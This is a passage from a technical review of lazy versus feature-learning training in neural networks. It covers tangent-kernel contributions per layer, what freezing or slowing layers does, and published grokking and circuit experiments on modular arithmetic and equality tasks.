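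Dandi and Jacot give this ratio as i² instead of i, apparently because they combine formulas for differently normalised polynomials. For σ(z) = z² − 1, for example, the readout's term is 2ρ² and the embedding's is 4ρ², so the ratio is 2. The correction doesn't affect their conclusion that early layers favour rapidly varying patterns.

With equal learning rates in NTK parametrisation, how much freezing a layer slows learning depends on both the layer and the pattern being learned. Freezing the embedding slows learning of degree-1 patterns at least twofold and of degree-4 patterns at least fivefold. Freezing the readout slows learning of degree-1 patterns at most twofold and of degree-4 patterns by at most a quarter.

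Dandi and Jacot also calculated the contributions in four-layer ReLU networks, using artificial data and images of handwritten digits, and found the same tendency. They point out that on real data the layers' terms may not share one set of patterns. If they don't, freezing a layer can change both the patterns and how fast the network learns them.

An experimenter can calculate each layer's term directly. *TorchNTK* (2022) presents a software library for doing so and applies it to a small four-layer network trained on handwritten digits. During training, the contrast between sixes and nines grew in the terms of the last three layers. The first layer's term also gained contrast between digits, but different inputs came to stand out in it.

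Depth, like width, can make the terms very unequal in size. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) shows that, for one class of activation functions, the parameters near the output dominate a deep network's kernel when all layers share a single learning rate.

### What a frozen layer still contributes

Lou, Mingard and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning and Signal Propagation in Deep Neural Networks*, describe K_l as the kernel that remains when every layer except l is frozen. For fully connected networks they split it into two factors:

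K_l(x, x′) = F_l(x, x′) × B_l(x, x′)

The forward factor F_l measures how similar the activations entering layer l are for the two inputs. The backward factor B_l measures how similarly the output responds to changes in layer l's units for the two inputs. A frozen layer's weights therefore still affect the backward factors of earlier layers and the forward factors of later ones.

We can also tell from the two factors which parts of the kernel can still change. F_l is constant if all the layers before l are frozen. B_l is constant if all the layers after l are frozen and the network is linear. In a nonlinear network, training the earlier layers can still change B_l, because it changes the activations in layer l and later layers, which affect how the output responds to each unit in layer l.

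### Freezing different layers

If only the readout learns, its forward factor is constant and its backward factor is 1. The kernel therefore cannot change, so the kernel distance is exactly zero at any width and for any initial weights. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) note in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the network and its linearised version are identical in this case.

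Freezing only the readout has this effect in a two-layer linear network, including the one-neuron model of Kunin and colleagues, but not in most nonlinear ones. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a two-layer network with every readout weight fixed at 1. Its activation function was h + ½εh², where ε controls the nonlinearity. Up to a constant factor, its kernel is

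K(x, x′) = (x·x′) · [1 + ε w̄·(x + x′) + ε² xᵀMx′]

where w̄ is the average of the embedding's weight vectors and M the average of their products wwᵀ. If ε is zero, only x·x′ is left, and the kernel is constant. Otherwise it changes as the embedding learns.

The target was the squared projection of the input onto one direction, and M aligned with that direction as the network learned features. The network also grokked without weight decay. A large output multiplier lengthened the delay between fitting the training data and generalising, while a small one removed it. The readout was frozen in every run, so the size of the output determined whether training started lazily.

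Freezing the embedding of a two-layer network leaves only the readout trainable, so training is lazy. In a deeper network, freezing the embedding guarantees only that the second layer's forward factor stays constant, and the remaining layers can still learn features.

In a language model, the embedding's forward factor for two single-token inputs is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they don't. The tokens' random embedding rows are nearly perpendicular, so the second layer's forward factor for different tokens is also close to 0 initially. If the embedding is trained, the rows of tokens with similar uses can move closer together, and what the second layer learns about one token then carries over to the other. If the embedding is frozen, later layers have to learn these similarities.

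Freezing a middle layer leaves trainable layers on both sides. Take a network with three weights and output f = abc, in which all the weights start at 0.1 and the target is 1:

| Weights that learn | Kernel | Time until the output reaches one half |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.0003 → 3 | 9.1 |
| two | 0.0002 → 0.2 | 35 |
| one | 0.0001, constant | 6,900 |

A frozen b acts as a forward multiplier of 0.1. Learning takes about four times as long, but the kernel still grows a thousandfold, so training stays rich. Freezing a second weight as well makes training lazy and multiplies the learning time by another factor of 200. An experimenter who froze two components separately and found only modest delays could therefore badly underestimate the effect of freezing them together.

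In larger networks, the middle layers' terms can also adapt most to the task. Lou and colleagues trained fully connected networks with ten layers of 256 units on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The terms of some middle layers came to match the labels much more closely than those of the first and last layers. But their measure doesn't depend on a term's size, so it doesn't show how much freezing one of these layers would slow the whole network's training.

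### Releasing a frozen layer

A temporary freeze changes the state from which the rest of training starts. Suppose the experimenter freezes the readout weight a until time 10 in the two-weight network whose weights both start at 0.1. By then, the other weight, w, has grown from 0.1 to 1.05, but the output has covered a tenth of the distance to its target. After the release, the output takes 0.46 more time units to reach one half, compared with 2.3 from the start of the control run.

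The output stays low while a is frozen, then rises quickly after the release because of what w learned during the freeze. The term that a contributes to the kernel is w², which had grown from 0.01 to 1.1 by then. The fast rise can therefore be mistaken for evidence that the network had only lacked a trainable a.

The second phase is also lazier than the control run. Its kernel only doubles, from 1.1 to 2.3, while the control run's kernel grows a hundredfold. The imbalance δ stays constant while both weights learn, but changes while one is frozen. Calculated with the learning rates used after the release, δ moves from 0 to −1.1 during the freeze. The second phase therefore starts with a strongly downstream imbalance, which makes it lazier.

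If the freeze lasts much longer, w fits the target almost alone. The remaining error is then too small to change a much, so a stays close to 0.1 after it is unfrozen. The length of a temporary freeze can therefore determine which layer changes most to fit the target.

### Random features and lazy training

A network that trains only its readout and a network that trains all its layers lazily both have constant kernels, but the kernels differ. The first network is a random-features model. Its hidden activations don't change, and its kernel contains only the readout's term. The lazy network's kernel contains every layer's term. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes both as fixed-feature methods but the lazy network's kernel as richer.

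The hidden layers of a lazy network learn, although their weights move very little. Lee and colleagues measured this movement in ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained for 131,072 steps on 128 images of handwritten digits. As the width n grew, the relative change in the embedding and readout weights fell as 1/√n, and that in the hidden weights fell as 1/n. The kernel's relative change fell roughly as 1/n.

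Freezing every layer but the readout can therefore change both how fast a lazy network trains and what it predicts at the end of training. For infinitely wide networks with a squared loss, Lee and colleagues show that training only the readout gives predictions with the same distribution as exact Bayesian inference, whereas training all the layers generally does not.

The term "random-feature model" can obscure this difference, because Chizat and colleagues also use it for a linearised two-layer network, whose features include the embedding's gradients. A reader has to check which weights were trainable in each before comparing two "random-feature" results.

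### Laziness in a single layer

Laziness can also be a property of a single layer. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a layer lazy with respect to a set of weights if updating those weights changes the layer's activations as it would in a linearised version of the layer, with a relative error that vanishes as the network becomes wider and deeper.

They apply the definition to transformers, where each block adds its output to a running sum h. With L for the number of blocks and F(h) for a block's output, the step is

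h → h + L^(−p) · F(h)

The exponent p (α in their notation) controls how much the network scales down each block as depth increases. In their smallest example, a block multiplies h by two trainable weights u and v. Updating both changes their product by

uΔv + vΔu + ΔuΔv

A linearised block has the first two parts but not the third. For the blocks' total change to h not to depend on depth, each block must contribute about 1/L, so each weight must move by about L^(p − 1). The third part is then L^(p − 1) times as large as the first two. At p = ½, this ratio is one tenth for 100 blocks and shrinks as the network deepens, so each block becomes lazy with respect to its own weights even though h still changes substantially. At p = 1, the third part is as large as the others at any depth. Dey and colleagues call this parametrisation CompleteP.

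Dey and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings. CompleteP was the only parametrisation that kept the best learning rate stable as depth changed. In a 179-layer model, CompleteP used 34% less computation than μP to reach the same loss, while p = ½ used about 24% more than μP. They offer laziness as a heuristic explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate it, because p also changes the blocks' learning rates and the size of their outputs.

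The same calculation applies to a slowed block. A learning-rate factor of 0.1 makes Δu and Δv ten times smaller, so it shrinks the first two parts tenfold and the third a hundredfold. For a single step, this reduces the block's nonlinearity as much as changing p from 1 to ½ would at a depth of 100.

Freezing u makes the block exactly linear in v at any depth. An attention head has the same structure, because its scores depend on the product of its query and key matrices. Freezing the key matrix makes the scores linear in the query matrix, as long as the head's inputs don't change. The rest of the transformer can remain in the rich regime.

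### Lost capacity

Freezing also reduces the number of trainable weights, which can leave the network unable to fit the task however long it trains. In the two-pattern example, layer 1 contributed 0.1 to the second pattern, so the network eventually learned that pattern with layer 2 frozen. If layer 1 had contributed nothing, the network would never have learned it.

Slowing a layer doesn't have this effect. In the one-neuron example with the target at 60° to the initial weights, slowing the embedding a hundredfold only delayed learning, whereas freezing it leaves three quarters of the initial loss permanently, because the readout can change the length of β but not its direction.

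Chizat and colleagues measure a lazy network's capacity by the number of independent directions in which small weight changes can move its output. If there are too few directions, training can settle at a local minimum although better weights exist further away. Laziness can therefore limit what a network fits even when no layer is frozen.

Results in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) can separate the effects of lost capacity from those of laziness. The paper compares three models with N hidden units and d inputs, each learning a quadratic function. The random-features model trains only the N readout weights. The linearised model trains the Nd embedding weights lazily. The full network also trains Nd embedding weights, but without linearisation, and keeps its readout fixed.

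Suppose the target depends equally on half of the input directions. For large networks, their formulas leave the following share of the error made by always predicting the average:

| Training | Trainable weights | Error with N = d/2 | Error with N = d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout only | N | 83% | 75% |
| Embedding only, linearised | Nd | 38% | 0% |
| Embedding only, full | Nd | 0% | 0% |

The readout-only and linearised models both have constant kernels, so laziness can't explain the difference between them. Ghorbani and colleagues used 450 inputs in their simulations. A quadratic function of that many inputs has about 100,000 coefficients, and when N = d/2 the readout-only model has only 225 weights to match them. The linearised and full networks have the same number of trainable weights, so the gap between those two is due to laziness. The linearised model is restricted to random directions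 set by its initial weights, while the full network can turn its weights towards the directions that matter. When N = d, the random directions cover the whole input space and the gap disappears. The gap due to laziness therefore depends on how much spare capacity the network has.

An experimenter can keep the number of trainable weights in a deep network fixed by adding frozen layers instead of freezing existing ones. Shen, Baevski and colleagues (2020) compared the two approaches on German–English translation in *Reservoir Transformers*. An encoder with six trainable layers scored 34.52 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Adding two frozen random layers raised the score to 34.80, whereas freezing two of the original six lowered it to 34.37. The sign of the effect therefore depended on whether the frozen layers replaced trainable ones, though the differences are small and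 each score is an average of only three runs.

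## What a network can and cannot learn in lazy training

In the comparison by Ghorbani and colleagues, a lazy network failed where a rich one with the same number of trainable weights succeeded. A lazy network can fail in three ways: it may be unable to fit its training data, it may fit them but give wrong answers on new examples, or it may answer new examples correctly without forming the circuit that a rich network would use. An experimenter who slows a layer and finds no circuit needs to know which of these happened and whether longer training would change it.

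### Fitting an addition table

Researchers first described grokking in networks trained on tasks such as modular addition. The task is to add two numbers between 0 and p − 1 and take the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 97, for example, 50 + 60 gives 13.

*Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) analyses a two-layer network that squares its hidden values. Each number enters as a list of p entries, with a one in its own place and zeros elsewhere, so the input does not show that 3 is closer to 4 than to 80. The paper studies two versions of the task. In the regression version, the network receives a, b and c and should output p if a + b gives c, and zero otherwise, so there are p³ possible examples. In the classification version, the network receives a and b and chooses c, so there are p² possible examples.

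They prove for the regression version that a lazy network can fit its training data if it is wide enough. Suppose there are m training examples and the width is n. The network has 3pn weights, and a lazy network can't match more arbitrary labels than it has trainable weights. It therefore fails for some labels if n is below m/(3p). It can fit any labels, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initial weights, if

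n > 36 ρ · ln(m/δ)

where ρ is the number of training examples that share the most common value of c. With p = 97 and 9,409 examples, the network is certain to fail for some labels at 32 hidden units or fewer. The guarantee of success, at 99% probability, starts only at about 48,000 units. Most networks in experiments lie between the two, so the experimenter has to test whether they can fit the data lazily.

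The proof of the guarantee uses only the readout's term of the tangent kernel, so the guarantee also holds if the embedding is frozen. Freezing the embedding removes two thirds of the trainable weights, which triples the minimum width to 97. A lazy or partly frozen network can therefore memorise the training data for this task if it is wide enough.

### Why a fixed kernel does badly on new sums

Mohamadi and colleagues' argument about new examples starts from a symmetry. A learning algorithm is permutation-equivariant if renaming the inputs doesn't change how well it learns. Suppose we swap the codes for 3 and 80 wherever they appear as the first number, in both the training and test data. This is equivalent to swapping the two sets of initial weights attached to those codes. Because the initial weights are random, both arrangements are equally likely, so the network learns the swapped task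 just as well on average.

The same is true of any renaming of the first numbers, the second numbers and the results, even if each is renamed differently. The real addition table is therefore no easier for a network to learn than a scrambled one. Mohamadi and colleagues prove this for gradient descent and extend it to Adam. It also holds in rich training, so the symmetry doesn't limit what a network can learn unless the kernel is also fixed.

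A kernel method's prediction is a weighted sum of m functions K(x, xᵢ), one for each training example xᵢ. The labels determine the weights but not the functions. By the symmetry, the method's average error on the real table equals its average error over all scrambled tables, so the same m functions have to work for every scrambling. But the scrambled tables differ from one another in nearly N independent ways, where N is the number of possible examples, and m functions can capture only a fraction of about m/N of them.

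For both versions of the task, the resulting bound on the squared error, as a share of the error from always predicting zero, is

share of error left ≥ 1 − 1/p − (m/N) · e^(2/(p − 1))

The network gains the 1/p by predicting the average everywhere. Mohamadi and colleagues summarise the bound as meaning that a kernel method must train on a constant fraction of all possible examples, however large p is.

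The error in the formula is an average over all N examples, including the training examples. A network that memorised its training data and predicted zero everywhere else would leave a share 1 − m/N of the error, which is almost the same as the bound. A permutation-equivariant kernel can therefore do little better than memorise. The table applies the formula to p = 97. The last column assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly, so all the remaining error falls on new examples.

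| Share of examples used in training | Least error over all examples | Least error on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 99% |
| 30% | 68% | 98% |
| 50% | 48% | 96% |
| 80% | 17% | 86% |

Measured by squared error, such a network has learned almost nothing about the other half of the table even after training on half of it. But squared error is a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose a network outputs 1% of the target value for the correct c and zero for every other c. It picks the right answer every time, yet its squared error is 98% of what it would be for predicting zero. The bound allows this error when the network trains on 30% of the examples. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture that a similar bound holds for accuracy but do not prove it. In their experiments, accuracy on new examples was poor while the kernel was nearly constant.

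The obstacle is that the kernel is fixed and encodes nothing about addition. A kernel that assigned high similarity to two examples whenever a + b − c left the same remainder would learn the regression version from a single correct sum. Random initial weights don't produce such a kernel, but encoding the numbers as positions on a circle would put some of that structure into the inputs, and the bound would no longer apply.

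### How much data a network needs once its kernel can change

In rich training, the functions K(x, xᵢ) change in response to the labels, so the same functions no longer have to serve for every scrambled table. Mohamadi and colleagues don't follow the network through this change. They consider networks that already fit the training data and whose largest weight is close to the smallest possible, and prove that these generalise from far fewer examples. In regression they need a fraction of order 1/p of all examples, and in classification about 1/p^(1/3). For p = 97, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

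| | Possible examples | Examples needed | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 912,673 | 9,409 | 1.0% |
| Classification | 9,409 | about 2,050 | 22% |

The constants matter at this size. Mohamadi and colleagues used twice as many examples as the classification formula gives, which would be 44% of the table at p = 97. The two classification results also use different measures, squared error for the kernel bound and the share of wrong answers for rich networks. The contrast between lazy and rich training is therefore much firmer for regression, where both results use squared error.

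The proof also leaves open whether training finds a solution with small weights. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by adding a tiny penalty on the largest weight, which they chose because other researchers had shown that Adam tends to keep that weight small. Their result requires that the largest weight not grow with p, and after training it didn't.

They also measured the tangent kernel during training, in the two-layer network and in a one-layer transformer. In both, the kernel barely changed until the network had fitted the training data, then changed drastically. They measured the size of the difference between the kernels, which rises even if the kernel only grows. Weights trained with cross-entropy tend to keep growing after the network has fitted its data, so some of the late change may be growth. Kernel distance ignores size, so it would show how much the kernel changed shape.

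### Which partly frozen networks the bound covers

Mohamadi and colleagues' definition of a kernel method requires the kernel to be chosen before training, without reference to the data. If the kernel could depend on the data, any learning algorithm could be written as a kernel method, and the definition would exclude nothing. Whether the bound covers a partly frozen network therefore depends on which part is frozen and at what values.

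The bound applies exactly to a two-layer network with its embedding frozen at random initial values, because training only the readout keeps the kernel constant. It covers a fully trainable lazy network only while the kernel stays nearly constant. Freezing the embedding may therefore prevent the network from ever generalising, even if the control run groks after a delay.

If the experimenter slows the embedding instead, the kernel can still change eventually, so the bound doesn't rule out late generalisation. But a run of fixed length may not distinguish slowing from freezing. After 10,000 steps, a network with an embedding factor of 0.001 can look identical to one with a factor of zero, although only the first could still generalise.

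The bound doesn't apply if the experimenter freezes the readout of the two-layer network, or the embedding of most deeper networks, because the layers that still learn can change the kernel.

The bound also fails if the frozen weights come from an earlier training run, because they may already contain information about which code stands for which number. Freezing a working component is therefore a very different experiment from freezing random weights, although experimenters would report a learning-rate factor of zero for both.

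### Delay and permanent failure

Kumar and colleagues showed in their polynomial model, the two-layer network with a fixed readout, that one setting can produce either outcome. With D inputs and the nonlinearity parameter ε set to 1, the initial kernel has strength 1/D for linear patterns and 2/D² for quadratic ones, so at D = 100 it is 50 times weaker for quadratic patterns. A lazy network therefore starts by fitting the training data with linear functions. The target, a squared projection of the input, has no linear part, so the error on new data rises at first.

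Kernel regression needs about D²/2 examples to learn this target, or 5,000 at D = 100, while a network that learns features needs a number roughly proportional to D. Between the two, the network can generalise only if its features change. Kumar and colleagues conclude that grokking requires three conditions:

- The strongest patterns of the initial kernel match the target poorly.
- The data are sufficient for a network that learns features, but not so plentiful that the training and test losses fall together.
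- Training starts lazily.

To test the effect of the match between kernel and target, they kept the inputs and replaced the labels with one of the kernel's patterns. The network generalised at once when the target was the strongest pattern, grokked when it was the 70th strongest, and never generalised from that amount of data when it was the 100th. They also varied the number of examples and found grokking only in the middle of the range.

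A large output multiplier α lengthened the delay before the network generalised, and a small one removed it. Kumar and colleagues also divided the learning rate by α², so the output started to change at the same speed in every run even though the regime differed. In the limit of very large α, the network never generalises. A small α also removed grokking in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with AdamW, which suggests that the explanation isn't limited to the polynomial model. Kumar and colleagues add that the role of adaptive optimisers such as Adam in grokking is still poorly understood.

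Their other modular-addition experiment shows that laziness can delay generalisation even where Mohamadi and colleagues' bound doesn't require it. A two-layer network with 100 hidden units, trained without weight decay on 90% of all pairs for p = 23, still grokked. For these values the bound is slightly below zero, so it rules nothing out. The total size of the weights rose during training, which contradicts the view that networks grok because their weights shrink.

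A fully trainable network can also leave lazy training late. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with one attention block to add modulo 117, using 20% of the pairs. Almost all their networks fitted the training data nearly perfectly within about the first thousand steps of a million-step run. They report that raising the effective learning rate, which for Adam is the learning rate divided by the length of the weight vector, could induce grokking at any point in training.

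If a slowed network lacks a circuit, that is therefore weak evidence that the network can't form it. Raising the learning rate again would test this directly, whereas training for longer may not be practical. Kunin and colleagues found that smaller initial embeddings make grokking happen earlier, which also fits this account because smaller weights raise the effective learning rate.

### Right answers without the circuit

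Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, examined both whether a network's predictions are accurate and how it reaches them. Their two-layer ReLU network receives two vectors of length d, joined end to end, and classifies them as same or different. It trains on pairs drawn from a fixed set of L vectors, called symbols, and is tested on new symbols. Tong and Pehlevan controlled richness by dividing the network's output by γ and scaling the learning rate by γ². Setting γ to 1 corresponds to μP, and values near zero make training lazy.

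The task has a solution with four hidden units. Each unit's weight vector has two halves, one for each input vector. In two of the units the halves are equal, or parallel, and these units raise the output. In the other two the halves are opposite, or antiparallel, and these units lower it. If the inputs are the same, the opposite halves cancel, so only the parallel units respond and the network answers "same". If the inputs differ, both kinds of unit respond about equally on average. The antiparallel units therefore need larger readout weights to win. If those weights are ρ times as large, the network recognises a different pair with probability

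(2/π) · arctan ρ

which is 94% at ρ = 10.

Rich networks found this kind of solution. Their weights became parallel or antiparallel, and the negative readout weights were generally larger. Tong and Pehlevan's approximate formula predicts 97.5% accuracy from five training symbols, regardless of vector length, and their simulations closely matched it.

Lazy networks can't turn their weights to make them parallel or antiparallel. They can still tell same pairs from different ones, because the two kinds of pair have different statistics. For example, the sum of all the entries in a pair has twice the variance if the two vectors are the same. One such sum is weak evidence about a single pair, but a wide network can combine many similar clues. Tong and Pehlevan prove that the error of an infinitely wide lazy network falls at least as fast as e^(−L/d²), up to a constant factor. The number of symbols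 needed therefore grows no faster than d², which is on the order of 4,000 at d = 64. This is an upper bound, so a lazy network may need fewer. In simulations, lazier networks needed many more symbols than rich ones, and the number rose with d roughly as predicted.

With enough symbols, the rich and lazy networks both answer correctly, but only the rich one contains the parallel and antiparallel units. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would find that making the network lazy had raised the amount of data it needed, but would have to inspect the weights to see that it had also prevented this circuit from forming.

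Rich training isn't always better. Tong and Pehlevan repeated the comparison with three image tasks. In the first two, the network had to recognise matching bit patterns and matching geometric shapes, and richer networks again learned from fewer examples. In the third, it judged whether two photographs from CIFAR-100 belonged to the same class, using features from a network already trained on other images. Richer networks generally did better here too, but the richest did worst, perhaps because it overfitted the small number of training images. Slowing a layer can therefore improve accuracy by making training lazier, even if that layer was not what limited accuracy.

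### Whether enough random features can replace learned ones

Sernau (2024) argues in *Infinite Width Models That Work* that researchers overrate feature learning. If a hidden unit would be more useful with its weight vector pointing in another direction, rich training turns the vector. In an infinitely wide network, another unit already points in the better direction, provided the random initial weights cover every direction. Training can instead increase the readout weight on that unit and reduce the weight on the first.

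Sernau proves that the readout can reproduce any change in the distribution of hidden units in this way. He adds that ordinary gradient descent on the readout is enough, because if a small change in the features would lower the loss, the equivalent change in the readout would too, and gradient descent won't stop while such an improvement is available. He concludes that freezing the features of an infinitely wide network doesn't affect its final quality.

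The argument is convincing about what a frozen network can represent and how low its training loss can go, but it doesn't establish how well the network does on new examples, because many readouts can fit the same training data. In Sernau's derivation, the trained network's output is a weighted sum of kernel functions, one for each training example, and the random features fix the kernel. Mohamadi and colleagues' bound covers outputs of this form. An infinitely wide network with frozen random features can represent the whole addition table, but after training on 30% of it, at least 68% of the squared error remains. Sernau's version of Adam changes only the weights in the sum, so the bound applies to it as well.

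Finite networks also contain very few of the possible units. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 10³⁰ lies within 30° of a given direction. A readout doesn't need a perfectly aligned unit, because it can combine many poorly aligned ones, but much of the error may remain, as in the readout-only model of Ghorbani and colleagues.

Sernau also trained a six-layer transformer on web text, replacing the MLPs (the fully connected parts of each block) with several alternatives and comparing the final losses. A standard kernel version, which imitates SGD, did worse than an ordinary MLP whose first matrix was frozen. Neither learns features in its hidden units, so a lack of feature learning can't explain the gap. A kernel version that imitates Adam closed the gap. Part of the difference between lazy networks trained with SGD and rich ones trained with Adam may therefore come from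 the optimiser rather than from laziness.

The Adam version matched only the frozen MLP. Sernau expects both to match the fully trained MLP at infinite width but leaves testing this to future work. The experiment replaced only the MLPs, so it did not test the effect of freezing attention.

Sernau's case is strongest when data are plentiful. Lazy networks can learn Kumar and colleagues' polynomial from about D²/2 examples and Tong and Pehlevan's task from about d² symbols. A circuit experiment uses a fixed dataset, so the experimenter needs to know whether it is large enough for a fixed kernel to learn the task. If so, making the network lazy may remove the circuit without reducing accuracy. Otherwise, the network will probably memorise the training data.

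### Attention

These results mostly concern two-layer networks without attention, whereas many circuits of interest depend on which tokens the attention heads attend to. When an infinitely wide fully connected network has random initial weights, its outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, which makes its lazy limit easy to calculate. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on the lazy limit of transformers, which found that the outputs are not Gaussian with a single attention head, but become Gaussian with many heads or when the attention scores are scaled as in μP. Small models built for circuit research often have one or a few heads per layer, so the standard lazy theory may not describe them well even if they are very wide.

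Lavie and colleagues' own theory describes attention that does learn features. They study the first half of an induction head, the part that labels each token with the one before it. A single attention layer receives a random sequence and has to output the preceding token at every position. They reduce the attention pattern to two quantities, the strength of uniform attention to the whole sequence and the strength of attention to the preceding token, and calculate which combination the data favour.

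With softmax attention, the attention pattern stays uniform when trained on few sequences. At about 300 sequences, the loss drops abruptly as attention shifts to the preceding token, and at 800 the pattern is sharp. Linear attention, which omits the softmax, changes more gradually. Training with Adam confirmed both predictions.

In a lazy attention layer with many heads, each head's attention pattern would barely change from initialisation. Small changes across many heads could still add up to the correct output, even if no single head attended mainly to the preceding token. A researcher looking for such a head would report that the circuit was missing, even though the network performed the task. This follows from the definition of lazy training, and Lavie and colleagues don't test it.

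Their calculation is also independent of learning rates. It gives the attention pattern that the data and the initial weight distribution favour, whether or not training reaches it. Any learning-rate factor above zero would leave that pattern unchanged, but freezing the attention weights would rule it out. With only 100 training sequences, the copying pattern isn't favoured at any learning rate, so an experimenter who slowed attention and found no copying head would have found none in the control run either.

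## Published circuit experiments with frozen or slowed parts

Freezing experiments give stronger evidence when a circuit forms than when it doesn't. If a partly frozen network lacks a circuit, the cause may be lazy training, lost capacity or too short a training run. Attention in a newly initialised transformer is usually spread almost evenly over the text, so a head that ends up attending mainly to one token has changed far more than lazy training allows.

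### A slow embedding and a fast decoder

Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained a small network to add two numbers from 0 to 9. Each number's embedding is a single trainable value. The network adds the two values and passes the sum to a decoder, made of several fully connected layers, that produces the answer.

If training spaces the ten values equally and in the right order, the decoder receives the same input for 5 + 9 and 6 + 8, so a decoder that has learned one sum also gets the other right. Liu and colleagues predicted a network's accuracy well from its embedding alone, and concluded that the network generalises because of this structure.

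They trained the embedding with Adam and the decoder with AdamW, and varied both learning rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². Of the 55 possible sums, they used 45 for training and ten for validation. They sorted the runs into four phases according to when accuracy passed 90%:

| Phase | Training accuracy within 100,000 steps | Validation accuracy within 100,000 steps | Delay between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
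| Comprehension | yes | yes | under 1,000 steps |
| Grokking | yes | yes | 1,000 steps or more |
| Memorisation | yes | no | – |
| Confusion | no | no | – |

Networks with a slow embedding and a fast decoder memorised. Those with a fast embedding and a very slow decoder generalised late because the decoder took so long to train. In the best networks, the embedding learned faster than the decoder, but not by too much.

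These results don't fit the usual bottleneck reasoning. Slowing the decoder makes a memorising network generalise, but slowing it much further delays generalisation again. An experimenter who tried only one slowdown factor could conclude either that the decoder was holding the network back or that it was learning too fast.

Liu and colleagues explain the phases as a competition between the embedding and the decoder, which is close to explaining them by whether training is lazy or feature-learning. A fast decoder fits the training sums before the embedding has moved far. A slow embedding is also equivalent to one that starts large, and Kunin and colleagues later found that transformers grok sooner when their embeddings start small. But perhaps only the embedding changes regime, since the decoder can learn its own features while the embedding stays nearly random.

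Some of the memorising networks might have generalised with more training. With Adam at a rate of 10⁻⁵, an embedding value can move by only about 1 over 100,000 steps, even if every step points the same way. If the values start in random order at distances of about 1, that is barely enough to sort them. There are also only ten validation sums, so a run must get all ten right to exceed 90%, and a single wrong answer classifies it as memorisation.

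Liu and colleagues also derived a formula for how long the embedding takes to become structured. The number of steps is proportional to 1/(λη), where η is the embedding's learning rate and λ depends on which sums are in the training data. If this formula held exactly, slowing the embedding tenfold would multiply the number of steps by ten and change nothing else. But the formula leaves out the decoder, and when Liu and colleagues compared it with real networks, they varied the amount of data and kept the embedding's learning rate at 0.001. The comparison therefore supports the predicted effect of data but doesn't test the effect of the learning rate.

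The other phase diagrams keep the embedding's learning rate at 0.001 and vary the decoder's learning rate and weight decay. A fast decoder with strong weight decay ended in confusion, and lost capacity is the more likely explanation here. With a decay strength of 10, AdamW keeps weights below about 0.1, which may be too small to produce the targets. At a decoder learning rate of 10⁻², the initial weights also decay substantially within about ten steps, compared with about 10,000 steps at 10⁻⁵.

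The boundaries between the phases should also shift with the decoder's width. In SP under Adam, a decoder ten times as wide learns about ten times as fast at the same learning rate. A pair of learning rates that gives comprehension in one network could then give memorisation in a wider one.

Liu and colleagues found the same four phases in a transformer that added modulo 53, with embeddings of size 256. The transformer grokked when both parts had the same training settings. Weight decay on the decoder made it generalise much earlier, and heavy dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, cut the time to generalise to under 1,000 steps. Liu and colleagues concluded that grokking results from poorly tuned hyperparameters. Later work supports the view that tuning matters, but not that a separate embedding layer plays a special role. Kumar and colleagues' polynomial model has no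 such layer, yet it grokked when its output multiplier made training lazy at the start.

### A faster embedding and a frozen one

If a slow embedding delays generalisation, a faster one should make it happen sooner. AlquBoj, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer*, tested this in fully connected networks that learn arithmetic modulo 97. The input has four tokens: the two numbers, the operation and an equals sign. Their embeddings, each of size 128, feed into a layer of 512 ReLU units, followed by the readout.

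A version without embeddings, which received the numbers as plain values, learned addition without a delay but never generalised on multiplication. With embeddings, the network generalised on both tasks, but only after a delay. AlquBoj and colleagues therefore consider embeddings central to grokking. But the two versions also start with different information, because plain values encode that 3 is next to 4 and random embeddings don't.

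They then multiplied only the embedding's learning rate by a ratio c. At c = 10, with Adam, a base rate of 0.01 and batches of 512 examples, the network generalised sooner on all four arithmetic tasks. Smaller ratios left the embedding undertrained, and larger ones made training unstable.

AlquBoj and colleagues derive the ratio from two differences between the embedding E and the first layer's weights W:

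c ∝ (σ_E / σ_W) × (f_W / f_E)

Here σ is the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector, and it determines the size of the other matrix's gradient. The frequency f is how often each matrix receives a gradient. W receives one at every step, but an embedding row receives one only when its token appears in the batch.

Neither difference explains the result well. In a random batch of 512 pairs, a given number has about a one in 40,000 chance of being missing, so f_W and f_E are practically equal. With 64 pairs, the chance is 27%, which fits the paper's finding that the choice of training examples matters more in small batches. Adam cancels differences in gradient size, so the first ratio should also have little effect.

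The parametrisation offers a simpler explanation. In SP under Adam, a shared learning rate that suits a layer with 512 inputs can be up to about 512 times too low for the embedding, ignoring constants. A ratio of 10 corrects part of this. AlquBoj and colleagues contrast their rule, which also depends on the next layer's weights, with Yang and Hu's scaling by width. But they used only one embedding size, so their experiment can't show whether the best ratio grows with width.

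A change of regime would also explain the faster generalisation, since an embedding with a higher learning rate behaves like one that starts smaller. AlquBoj and colleagues tested smaller initial embeddings separately and found that they also helped.

They also froze the embedding, and report that the network converged slowly, which they attribute to limited flexibility. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, report a stronger effect in a similar network, where freezing the embedding suppressed grokking. Neither gives numbers for the frozen runs, but the set-ups differ in several ways:

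| | AlquBoj and colleagues | Salah and Yevick |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 97 | 53 |
| Share of pairs used for training | 30% | 50% |
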